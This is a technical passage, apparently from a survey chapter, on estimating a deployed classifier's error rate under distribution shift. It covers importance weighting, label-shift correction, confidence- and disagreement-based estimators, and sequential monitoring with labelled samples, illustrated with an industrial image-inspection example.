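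The most demanding assumption is that the calibration set represents the shifts that will occur in service. The polyp system was accurate on 74% of images from one outside source and 33% from another. If the developer calibrated on the easier source and half the service images came from the harder one, the tree would give an accuracy of about 80% when the true accuracy was 60%. The method also assumes that the detector's error rates stay constant. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest replacing the single shifted branch with several levels of expected accuracy.

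A larger version of the tree adds a branch for whether the detector flags the input, so that flagged cases can go to a doctor. Using illustrative costs for the polyp system, the researchers estimated that when more than about 40% of images were shifted, running the system without a detector would cost more than having doctors check every case. With a detector, the threshold was about 90%.

The tree uses the accuracy measured in each condition during earlier tests, so it can improve a forecast but can't show that those accuracies still hold.

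### Novelty and error

The correct answer for a familiar kind of input can change, as it did for the faint lines when the alloy changed, and a detector that uses only the images cannot detect this. An input can also be new without being difficult. If a new camera adds a thin border to every picture, a classifier will separate test images from service images almost perfectly, but the border may affect the system's performance as little as COVID-19 affected that of the chest X-ray classifier.

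In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) measured novelty and error separately. They trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal recordings of the brain's electrical activity, then altered the test recordings to mimic mistakes that could happen in a clinic, such as using the wrong sampling rate or swapping electrodes.

Scores based on the classifier did little better than chance at finding most of the alterations. When the researchers doubled the sampling rate, the AUROC was 0.38 for confidence and 0.45 for energy. Signal in the Noise, a method the two had developed earlier with a colleague, reached 0.99. It uses a generative model trained to turn random noise into realistic recordings. Running the model backwards turns a recording into ordinary noise if it resembles the training data, and otherwise leaves a detectable pattern.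 The method did worse on small changes, with an AUROC of 0.75 when two electrodes were swapped and 0.60 for the mildest removal of slow brain waves.

The researchers then tried three rules for when the classifier should withhold an answer: if the recording looked too unfamiliar, if the classifier's confidence was too low, or if either was true. They set the unfamiliarity threshold using only familiar recordings, aiming to reject 1% of them.

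| Reason for withholding an answer | Original recordings: answered | Original recordings: accuracy | Original and altered: answered | Original and altered: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never withhold | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Low confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The novelty score removed nearly all of the altered recordings but almost none of the one in five original recordings that the classifier got wrong. Most of those were familiar but hard to classify, and low confidence was a better sign of them. An operator who wants to know the error rate therefore needs more than a novelty score. The next section covers some estimators that predict error directly.

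Each altered recording has an unaltered version, which makes the comparison unusually clean, but changes in real clinics will be messier. Bomatter and Gouk also found that some alterations reduced accuracy much less than others, so the size of a novelty score doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy will fall.

### The case against general-purpose detectors

The weakness of confidence scores on brain recordings fits the argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) that neither confidence scores nor feature distances establish whether an input came from a different source. A confidence score shows whether a classifier is unsure which of its known classes an input belongs to, and a feature distance shows whether the input has unusual features.

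The researchers trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because its training had not required it to tell them apart. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.54. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. A photograph that contains several of ImageNet's objects lowers a classifier's confidence, and confidence-based scores could barely distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

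To see how much better a feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a developer normally can't do before release. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on a hard collection of images. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a more flexible classifier might extract more from the same features. Existing detectors did considerably worse. Training the original classifier to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images usually improved detection of new kinds of object, but it reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar objects, so a developer who improves the detector this way could make the system less reliable.

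Li and colleagues also doubt that generative models are a general solution. These models estimate how common an input is among familiar data, but the best detector compares that with how common the input is among unfamiliar data. Suppose a brightness reading averages 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that flags high readings catches 64% of the unfamiliar images, while one that flags extreme readings in either direction catches 52%. If the unfamiliar images instead average −2, the first detector catches almost none of them and the second still catches 52%.

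So no detector can be best for every shift, and for a similar reason, none can even be adequate for every shift. A useful detector has to accept most familiar images, and a new kind of input may resemble the ones it accepts. In learning theory terms, novelty detection isn't learnable without some assumption about the novel inputs.

Later work mostly accepts the criticism of confidence scores but disagrees about how much of the problem is permanent. Bomatter and Gouk regard their results as strong support for Li and colleagues on classifier-based scores, but their best generative method worked well. Performance depended heavily on which generative score they used. When they removed fast brain waves, a detector that flagged recordings with a low probability under the model had an AUROC of 0.016, because the model nearly always assigned altered recordings a higher probability than originals.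 A detector that flagged probabilities far from the usual value, in either direction, had an AUROC of 0.975.

Some poor results also come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose supposedly unfamiliar images included a category the model had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as complementary to the critique, since repairing a benchmark doesn't change what a confidence score measures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) criticises the usual practice of evaluating familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, when a system in service has to handle both.

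Rozumnyi and colleagues' results suggest that detection often fails for lack of information about what the new inputs are. They tested models that match images with text, giving each model the ImageNet categories and a list of other things an image might show. The lowest miss rate was 51% when a language model wrote the lists, but 6% when the researchers supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects.

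Before release, a developer has to guess what those objects will be, but the operator of the image-reading system can later train a classifier to separate actual service images from the test images. The operator may find that the images the classifier most confidently assigns to service are dark, or that a new camera has added a border to them. The operator can then build a detector for poor light, or ignore the border if a sample of verified answers shows that it does no harm.

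## Estimating the error rate without outcome labels

Suppose nobody had reviewed the image-reading system's outputs. The operator would still have the customers' images, the system's answers and its confidence in each answer, and the developer would have the test images with their verified answers. Several methods use these records to estimate the error rate in service. Because the same records can fit very different error rates, every method needs an assumption about what has stayed the same since the tests.

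### Reweighting the test cases

Importance weighting is the correction for covariate shift mentioned earlier. It weights each test case $x_i$ by how many times more common such cases are in service than in the tests:

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}\,e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the system got the case wrong and 0 if it got it right.

Suppose the developer's 1,000 test images consist of 900 in good light, with 45 errors, and 100 in poor light, with 20 errors. If 30% of service images are in poor light, each poor-light test image counts three times and each good-light one counts 0.78 times. The weighted errors then add up to 35 + 60 = 95 per 1,000 images, an estimated error rate of 9.5%.

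Nobody recorded the light, but an analyst can get the weights by training a classifier to tell service images from test images. If the training set has equal numbers of each, an image's weight is the probability the classifier assigns to "service" divided by the probability it assigns to "test". For a dark image these would be 75% and 25%, which gives the weight of 3. The analyst doesn't have to identify the condition that changed, as long as the classifier detects the differences that affect the error rate.

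The estimate becomes unstable when a condition is common in service but rare in the tests. If only 10 of the 1,000 test images were dark, each would have a weight of 30, and one extra error among them would raise the estimate by three percentage points. Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this, but with a cap of 5, the estimate in this example would be about 6%, when the true rate is 9.5%.

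Weights are also hard to estimate when the inputs have many features and only a few have changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) compares a new estimator with several others on simulated shifts of this kind, using linear models. The new estimator's detection power (roughly, the share of real changes in performance that it detects) was 0.848, against about 0.14 for the others, which did worst when performance had changed a lot. The simulation matched the new estimator's assumption, so the gap may be smaller on naturally occurring shifts.

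### Recovering outcome frequencies from the confusion matrix

To correct for label shift, the operator needs to know how often the system gives each answer in service. The operator also needs a confusion matrix from the developer, which counts the system's answers in the tests against the correct ones. Suppose the image-reading system had these results on 10,000 machine parts.

| System's answer | Part is sound | Part is cracked |
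|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,025 | 175 |
| Cracked | 475 | 325 |

The system made 650 errors, which is the familiar 6.5%. It caught 65% of the cracked parts and wrongly called 5% of the sound ones cracked. In service it now calls 14% of parts cracked. The formula that corrected for an imperfect grader gives the true share of cracked parts:

$$\frac{14-5}{65-5}=15\%.$$

The system misses 35% of cracked parts and is wrong about 5% of the rest, so if 15% of parts are cracked, its estimated error rate is 0.15 × 35% + 0.85 × 5% = 9.5%. Importance weighting also gave 9.5% for darker images. To reduce errors, a customer should buy lamps if the images are darker, or ask the supplier about the quality of the parts if more of them are cracked.

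With more than two outcomes, the analyst solves a set of equations:

$$w=C^{-1}q.$$

Here $C$ is the confusion matrix as shares of all test cases, $q$ lists how often the system gives each answer in service, and $w$ lists the factor by which each outcome's frequency has changed. In the example, $w$ is 3 for cracked parts and 0.89 for sound ones. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) traces the two-outcome correction to Forman's 2008 work. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) popularized it in machine learning.

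The equations have a single solution only if the system responds differently to each outcome. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) states this condition as linear independence of the average outputs for each outcome, and notes that a reasonably accurate classifier satisfies it. A poor classifier may barely satisfy it, and small errors then greatly distort the result, as happened when a weak detector estimated the mix of lighting.

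Another approach uses the system's probabilities as well as its answers. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called expectation maximisation. The analyst starts with the share of cracked parts in the tests, adjusts the probability for every service image to fit that share, and takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new share. The analyst repeats these steps until the share stops changing, and the final share is the estimate. If the share were 15%, for example, an image with a 20% probability of showing a crack under the test share would have an adjusted probability of about 46%.

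This procedure requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the images given a 20% probability of showing cracks do show them. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Popordanoska and colleagues compared four ways of estimating the weights on an image dataset with 100 categories, and a version of the confusion-matrix method that limits extreme weights worked best for their purpose.

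Both approaches fail if cases with the same outcome start to look different. Suppose 15% of parts are cracked, but the new cracks are finer and the system catches only 40% of them. It will call 10.25% of parts cracked, and the correction will give an estimate of 8.75% cracked and an error rate of 7.6%, when the true error rate is about 13.3%.

Light and cracks might also change together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) covers cases where the outcomes and a few input features shift at once, and proves that, under some further conditions, the data are enough to determine performance. An operator who uses its method doesn't have to choose between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift, but still has to assume that most features behave as before.

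### Thresholded confidence

If a classifier's confidence were perfectly calibrated in service, its average confidence would equal its accuracy and would be enough to estimate the error rate. Calibration on the test images doesn't guarantee calibration in service, because a classifier can stay confident about unfamiliar images that it gets wrong.

Garg and colleagues propose a correction called average thresholded confidence. The developer chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of test cases with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate in the tests. The share of service cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate:

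$$\Pr_P\big(s(x)<t\big)=R_P,\qquad \hat R_Q=\Pr_Q\big(s(x)<t\big).$$

The score $s(x)$ can be the highest probability the system assigns to any answer, or a measure of how concentrated its probabilities are on a few answers.

The image-reading system made errors on 6.5% of test images, so the developer chooses the threshold that 93.5% of test images score above. If 90% of images score above it in service, the estimated error rate is 10%. The method requires only that the number of images below the threshold rises and falls with the number of errors, even if those images aren't the ones the system gets wrong.

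Whether the estimate stays accurate after a shift depends on the system. Suppose 5% of good-light images and 20% of poor-light ones fall below the confidence threshold, matching the error rates. If poor light rises to 30% of cases, the estimate rises to the correct 9.5%. But a system that is too confident in poor light might have 6.1% of good-light images and 10% of poor-light ones below the threshold. That also gives 6.5% for the test mix, but at 30% poor light the estimate would be only 7.3%. Importance weighting would give the correct 9.5% here, because this is an ordinary covariate shift.

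If the correct answers change, the estimate may stay the same. With the new alloy described earlier, the faint lines on 300 of every 10,000 parts are cracks instead of scratches, but the images look the same. The system's confidence therefore still exceeds the threshold on 93.5% of images, and the estimate stays at 6.5% even though the true error rate has risen to 9.5%.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets, unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, and shifts from real applications. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence that confidence often falls with accuracy in these datasets, but an operator can't tell from it whether the same is true of a change that has just happened.

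A related method, difference of confidence, uses regression to estimate how much accuracy usually changes when average confidence changes. The developer draws many samples from the labelled test data, making them resemble the expected shift where possible, and fits the regression to them. This can correct for overconfidence on dark images if the samples include enough of them.

### Testing for a fall larger than a margin

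An operator may care less about the exact error rate than about whether accuracy has fallen too far. The *Suitability Filter* (2025) provides a statistical test for this. A second model, the correctness estimator, uses signals such as the classifier's confidence to predict the probability that each answer is right. The operator then compares the average probability on the test data with the average on the unlabelled service data.

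The comparison is a non-inferiority test, which assumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin $m$. The system is declared suitable only if the data make that unlikely. Suppose $m$ is two percentage points and estimated accuracy has fallen by half a point. If the standard error of the difference is 0.4 points, the fall is plausibly no more than about 1.2 points, and the system passes. If the standard error is 1 point, the fall could be 2.1 points and the system doesn't pass, although this might only mean that the operator needs more images. An ordinary test for any difference would find no significant change in the smaller sample, which could be mistaken for evidence that accuracy had held up.

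The paper describes about 29,000 experiments. On FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite photographs, the filter was 100% accurate at detecting drops in accuracy of more than 3%. But the test's guarantee depends on the correctness estimator being calibrated on the service data, which no one can ensure without labels. With the new alloy, the estimator's probabilities would be the same as before. Given enough images, the system would pass the test with the margin set at two points, even though its accuracy had fallen by three.

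### Disagreement between models

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier estimators for relying only on the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased when the data shift. It proposes adding guidance from a separate foundation model, a large model that works across many kinds of data. Disagreement methods also compare several sets of predictions, but these often come from closely related models.

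One method, which Moreo describes under the name Generalisation Disagreement Equality, uses the disagreement between neural networks of identical design to estimate their error rate. For example, 80% of the networks might answer "cracked" for each image in a group where 80% of the parts really are cracked. Two randomly chosen networks would then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and a randomly chosen network would be wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the networks' votes match the true frequencies in every such group, the overall disagreement rate equals the overall error rate.

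Networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and then their disagreement rate is lower than their error rate. After the change of alloy, for example, they might all wrongly classify the parts with faint lines as sound, so those errors would produce no disagreement.

High disagreement between two networks is stronger evidence about their error rates than low disagreement. When they give different answers for the same image, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 30% of images, their average error rate is at least 15%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If the developer had predicted 6.5% for both networks, at least one prediction was too low, though it could be the one for the network that wasn't released.

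Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to raise an alarm when performance is likely to have deteriorated. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

1. The developer trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each image, which makes it possible to sample many slightly different sets of predictions cheaply.
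2. The developer draws many batches of familiar images that were not used in training. For each batch, the program samples sets of predictions, compares each with the network's average prediction, and records the highest disagreement rate.
3. In service, the program calculates the same figure for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds nearly all of the recorded ones.

Suppose the highest disagreement rate exceeds 12% in 50 of 1,000 familiar batches. An operator who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would set the limit at 12%, and a service batch with a rate of 15% would set off the alarm. The operator doesn't need to keep the training data, which is useful if the data contains patients' records.

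Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on heart-disease records from different hospitals, two versions of a collection of small photographs, microscope images of lymph nodes, and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. They report that D3M raised few false alarms when a shift was harmless and was competitive with standard methods at detecting harmful shifts. They also prove that D3M can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones under certain assumptions about the shift and the correct answers.

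The sampled predictions initially agreed too often because only the last layer varied. The researchers therefore adjusted how spread out the answer probabilities were, then had the program choose answers at random according to them. The disagreement rate now depends partly on the network's ordinary uncertainty, so D3M may share some weaknesses with confidence scores.

### Population changes and pipeline faults

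The methods so far treat the recorded inputs as accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when the software that prepares the inputs breaks. Its main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening may fall because customers have lost interest, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the program that matches listening events to accounts has failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

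Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport, which *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses to estimate performance, suits cases where the records' features have changed but their outcomes have not. It pairs each new record with a labelled old one, keeping the total change between pairs as small as possible, and assumes both have the same outcome. Leest and colleagues tried both methods on simulated changes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many cancellations the model catches with how often its warnings are right.

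| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The method that worked best when the customers changed was worse than using no method when the software failed, and vice versa. When both happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave the smallest error.

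Counterfactual model testing handles changes to the inputs themselves separately from changes in their mix. Suppose a software update darkens some of the images that customers send to an image-reading system, while the mix of parts in those images also changes. The operator applies the same darkening to the same proportion of its labelled test images. It then reweights the test images to match the new mix, using only information that the update did not affect, such as the part number. Finally, it runs the system on these images and estimates the error rate as the weighted share of answers that don't match the labels.

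The researchers did this for six kinds of fault, including missing fields, out-of-date records and changed definitions. The next table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when data were missing and the population had also changed. TableShift is a collection of 12 public datasets.

| Method | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
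| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Recreate only the fault | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Recreate only the population change | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Recreate both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Recreating both changes usually gave the best estimate, but assuming no change did slightly better for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data.

These results come from favourable conditions. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified every one. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the estimates got worse, although recreating the known faults still helped. They also followed the subscription model over 12 simulated weeks of service, in which labels arrived after 37 days. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly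 doubled, and the estimate missed the fall. It also fell without the added faults, and the cause is unknown.

Separating the two kinds of change also helps validate an envelope. If the system makes errors only because an update darkened the files, the developer's prediction for the original images may still be right. The same experiment showed that the size of a fault is a poor guide to the damage it does. In week 6 the program failed to find many customers' profiles, but fixing that would have helped very little, while correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped most.

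### When the ranking of methods reverses

Moreo compared estimators under covariate shift and label shift. For covariate shift, he trained language models to classify reviews from one website as positive or negative, then tested them on mixtures with a growing share of reviews from another site. For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets and randomly varied the share of positive cases. Each test sample had 250 cases.

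The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best. The comparison included 14 methods under covariate shift and 11 under label shift, so the ranks in the two columns are not quite on the same scale. LEAP uses the label-shift assumption to estimate every cell of the confusion matrix in service.

| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 6.18 | 7.15 |
| Thresholded confidence | 5.03 | 5.65 |
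| Difference of confidence | 4.70 | 4.17 |
| LEAP | 6.13 | 4.05 |

LEAP was the best method under label shift, but under covariate shift it was no better than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. Difference of confidence did well in both settings, though it had some advantage under label shift because Moreo fitted it on samples with varying shares of positive cases, like those in the test. None of the methods could fully compensate for a large covariate shift.

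The reversal in rankings between the two kinds of shift was greater, and almost complete, when the task was to estimate how common each outcome had become. One method, adapted from a calibration technique called TransCal, came first under covariate shift and last under label shift. An operator who corrects for the wrong kind of shift may therefore do worse than one who makes no correction. Moreo concludes that choosing a method requires being fairly sure which shift has occurred, and calls for more research on detecting it.

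Results also varied within one kind of shift. For a RoBERTa model trained on Yelp's business reviews and tested on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, assuming no change in accuracy gave estimates that were off by 11.3 percentage points on average. Thresholded confidence reduced that error to 2.6 points. For the same model trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on longer film reviews from IMDb, assuming no change gave an error of only 2.5 points, while thresholded confidence gave 5.4.

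Another comparison, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), covers a wide range of image classifiers and shifts. It adds dispersity, a measure of how widely a model's predictions spread across the possible answers. A failing classifier may confidently put nearly everything in one category, and dispersity can reveal this when confidence doesn't. Measures that combined the two generally did best. But a working classifier should also put nearly everything in one category when a factory receives a batch of almost entirely sound parts, so the operator still needs some idea of how common each outcome is.

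### How much an unchecked estimate is worth

Importance weighting and label-shift correction keep the error rates measured in testing and change only the mix of cases. If 30% of service images are dark, importance weighting gives an overall error rate of 9.5% whether the system's error rate on dark images is still 20% or has risen to 50%. The result is an updated forecast, so an operator who treated it as confirmation of the envelope would be counting the developer's test results twice.

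Confidence and disagreement depend on how the system responds to the new images, so they can sometimes show that a predicted rate is out of date. In an earlier example, customers installed lamps that left only very dark images in the poor-light category. The category's error rate rose from 20% to 35%, while the overall average stayed the same. A much larger share of the remaining poor-light images would probably fall below the confidence threshold, but this would give an operator a reason to check some of those answers only if they calculated the estimate separately for poor light.

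Agreement between several methods is only limited evidence that their estimate is right. After the change of alloy, all the methods that use only the images and the system's outputs would give 6.5%. If methods disagree by more than chance can explain, at least one of their assumptions must be wrong. If importance weighting gives 9.5% and thresholded confidence gives 15%, the system may be less accurate in some conditions than it was in the tests, or it may only have become less confident.

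An estimate that stays low gives an operator only limited reassurance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a harmful change that affects the system's confidence, a 10% chance of one that alters only the correct answers, and an 80% chance of no harm. A method raises an alarm in 90% of cases of the first kind and in 5% of the others. An alarm raises the probability of harm from 20% to about 70%, easily enough to justify verifying some answers. Without an alarm, the probability falls only to about 12%. Even a method that caught every change in confidence would lower it only to about 11%, because it would still miss most changes in the correct answers.

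## Testing the envelope with a sample of labelled cases

An operator can distinguish an error rate of 9.5% from the predicted 6.5% using about 470 randomly chosen images with verified answers. The test requires no assumption about the kind of shift, so it would reveal errors from the new alloy as readily as errors from poor light, as long as the reviewers inspect the parts and not just the images.

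The number of labels needed depends on the predicted rate $p_0$ and the rate $p_1$ that the operator wants to be able to detect:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2\approx 470.$$

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate. The operator rejects the forecast if at least 40 of the 470 outputs are wrong. A system that performs as predicted will make about 31 errors on average, and one with an error rate of 9.5% will make about 45.

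At ten minutes per answer, one person needs about two working weeks to verify 470 answers. Large failures take far fewer labels to detect, since about 40 are enough to tell a failure rate of 20% from one of 6.5%. But telling 8% from 6.5% takes about 1,800, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed.

These figures are calculated as if 6.5% were exact, but it is an estimate from a limited number of tests. If the developer found 65 errors in 1,000 test images, the true error rate under test conditions could easily be 7%. An operator would need about 1,000 labels to detect the same three-point gap between service and test performance, rather than between service and the stated forecast.

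### Checking the results as they arrive

An ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if operators look at the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance, and few will want to wait for the 470th label. The observed error rate fluctuates, so every extra look is another chance to see it when it happens to be high. With ten evenly spaced looks, an ordinary two-sided 5% test raises a false alarm about 19% of the time, and if the looks continued for ever, it would be certain to raise one.

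In clinical trials, researchers usually deal with this by scheduling their looks in advance. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) notes that a fixed schedule is rarely feasible for online experiments, and the same is probably true of a product in continuous use. The operator could instead divide the 5% risk among an unlimited series of looks, for example 3% for the first and 0.03% for the tenth. This is valid but wasteful, because successive looks share most of their data.

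A confidence sequence, which the statistician Herbert Robbins and his colleagues pioneered, avoids both problems. It is a series of intervals $C_t$, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true error rate $R$:

$$\Pr(R\in C_t\text{ for every }t\ge 1)\ge 0.95.$$

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes one way to build the interval. For each candidate error rate, the operator keeps a running score that starts at 1, as in Luo and colleagues' test for robots. The interval contains every candidate whose score is below 20. The score for the true rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can check the interval as often as they like.

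For the predicted error rate of 6.5%, the operator could multiply the score by 1.46 after each error and by 0.968 after each correct output. If the true rate is 9.5%, the score will reach 20 after just under 500 cases on average, but the operator will need about 700 cases for an 80% chance of reaching it. Continuous checking therefore takes about 50% more labels than a single check at 470 cases, but it lets the operator stop early if the system is much worse than predicted. At a true error rate of 20%, the score will reach 20 after about 65 cases on average.

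*Confidence Horizons* (2026) discusses a looser version of the confidence sequence, called an asymptotic confidence sequence. With it, an operator who starts with a large enough sample can check repeatedly and stop early with only a small increase in the false-alarm rate.

### An alarm that allows for a tolerance

With enough labels, an operator will detect increases in the error rate that are too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose raising an alarm only when

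$$L_t>U+\varepsilon.$$

Here $U$ is an upper confidence limit on the error rate in the tests, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. $L_t$ is a lower limit, from a confidence sequence, on the average error rate in service after $t$ labelled cases. A false alarm can happen only if one of the limits is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

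The tolerance can determine whether the operator detects the problem at all. With 65 errors in 1,000 test images, $U$ is about 8.2%. If the tolerance is two percentage points, the alarm level is 10.2%, and an error rate of 9.5% will almost never trigger it. With no tolerance, the alarm level is 8.2%, and the operator would need more than 3,600 labels to have a good chance of detecting an error rate of 9.5%. An operator who wants to test the forecast itself can instead use a fixed alarm level, such as the predicted 6.5%.

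Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the rule on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred some of the digits, drew zigzags over others, and moved others off centre. The alarm went off consistently only when they moved the digits, although people would probably find that change the least troublesome of the three. An operator judging the harm by eye might therefore have worried about the wrong change.

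In one test, a monitor that raises an alarm when new cases stop resembling earlier ones failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because nothing changed afterwards. A new customer whose images had always been dark would present the same problem.

Because $L_t$ concerns the average since release, a long good record can delay an alarm. If the system makes errors in 6.5% of its first 1,000 cases and 20% of the next 100, the average is still 7.7%. Starting a new test at every case solves this but weakens the protection against false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm risk of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least $1/\delta$ cases. When $\delta$ is 5%, that is only 20 cases. An operator who wants a guarantee of 10,000 cases has to set $\delta$ at 0.01%.

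### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by using a second model to guess the correct answers. The operator uses these guesses to estimate the system's average error over many unlabelled cases, then corrects the estimate with a small labelled sample.

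Suppose a second model reads 10,000 unlabelled images and disagrees with the image-reading system on 7% of them. Reviewers check another 400 images and find that the system got 38 wrong, or 9.5%. The second model disagrees with the system on 28 of those 400, or 7%, so counting disagreements as errors underestimates the error rate by 2.5 percentage points. Adding this correction to the 7% from the unlabelled images gives an estimated error rate of 9.5%.

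In general, let $\hat e$ be 1 if the guess implies an error and 0 if it doesn't, and let $e$ be the same for the verified answer. The estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat e_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\eta\,\hat e_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of unlabelled cases, $n$ is the number of labelled ones, and $\eta$ is the weight given to the guesses. The example uses a weight of 1. Even if the second model guesses badly, the estimate is right on average, because the labelled sample comes from the same service and measures how badly it guesses. The correction for an automated grader described earlier has no such protection if the grader's error rates have changed since someone measured them.

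But bad guesses make the estimate less precise. If 24 of the 28 implied errors are real, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the 400 labels alone. The operator would need about 730 labels to match that precision without the guesses. If only 7 of the 28 are real, the standard error rises to 1.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the second model. Zhang and colleagues therefore use earlier data to adjust the weight given to the guesses. In this example, the best weight is about 0.8 for the good guesses and 0.16 for the bad ones.

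Their monitor uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule. In the experiments, one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones arrived at each step. The table shows when the true average error rate rose above the permitted level and when each monitor typically raised an alarm.

| Task | Permitted level passed | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy photographs | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
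| Answering questions that became harder | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm on the photographs during the experiment. But adding unlabelled cases to the labelled ones brought the alarm forward by only 30 or 40 steps, which saved as many labels out of several hundred. The estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1 in a single step, so the confidence sequence has to allow for a wider range of values, which offsets part of the gain in precision. When the program adjusted the weight in the question-answering task, better guesses brought the average alarm forward from step 509 with the weakest of five guessing models to step 450 with GPT-4.1.

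The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept. A stricter limit would delay alarms from both monitors. In a separate check with no harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

### Recording the condition of each sampled case

All of these methods estimate the average error rate with less work or more safely, but the reviewers can't tell from the average alone whether the envelope was wrong. To find out, they should record the light in each of the 470 images as well as whether the system's answer was right. This adds a few seconds to a check that may take ten minutes. Suppose they get these results.

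| Light | Images | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% confidence interval | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 329 | 16 | 4.9% | 3% to 8% | 5% |
| Poor | 141 | 28 | 19.9% | 14% to 27% | 20% |
| All | 470 | 44 | 9.4% | 7% to 12% | 6.5% |

The developer expected about 47 poor-light images in a sample of this size, and the reviewers found 141. Poor-light images therefore make up about 30% of images in service, with a confidence interval from 26% to 34%. At that share, the developer's predictions give an average of 9.5%. The envelope looks right, and the forecast failed because the share of poor-light images had risen.

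The evidence about the mix is much stronger than the evidence about the separate error rates. If both predicted rates are exactly right, the new mix accounts for the whole three-point gap. But the two groups' error rates are uncertain enough that changes in them could still have raised or lowered the average by about 2.6 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take more than 3,000 labels.

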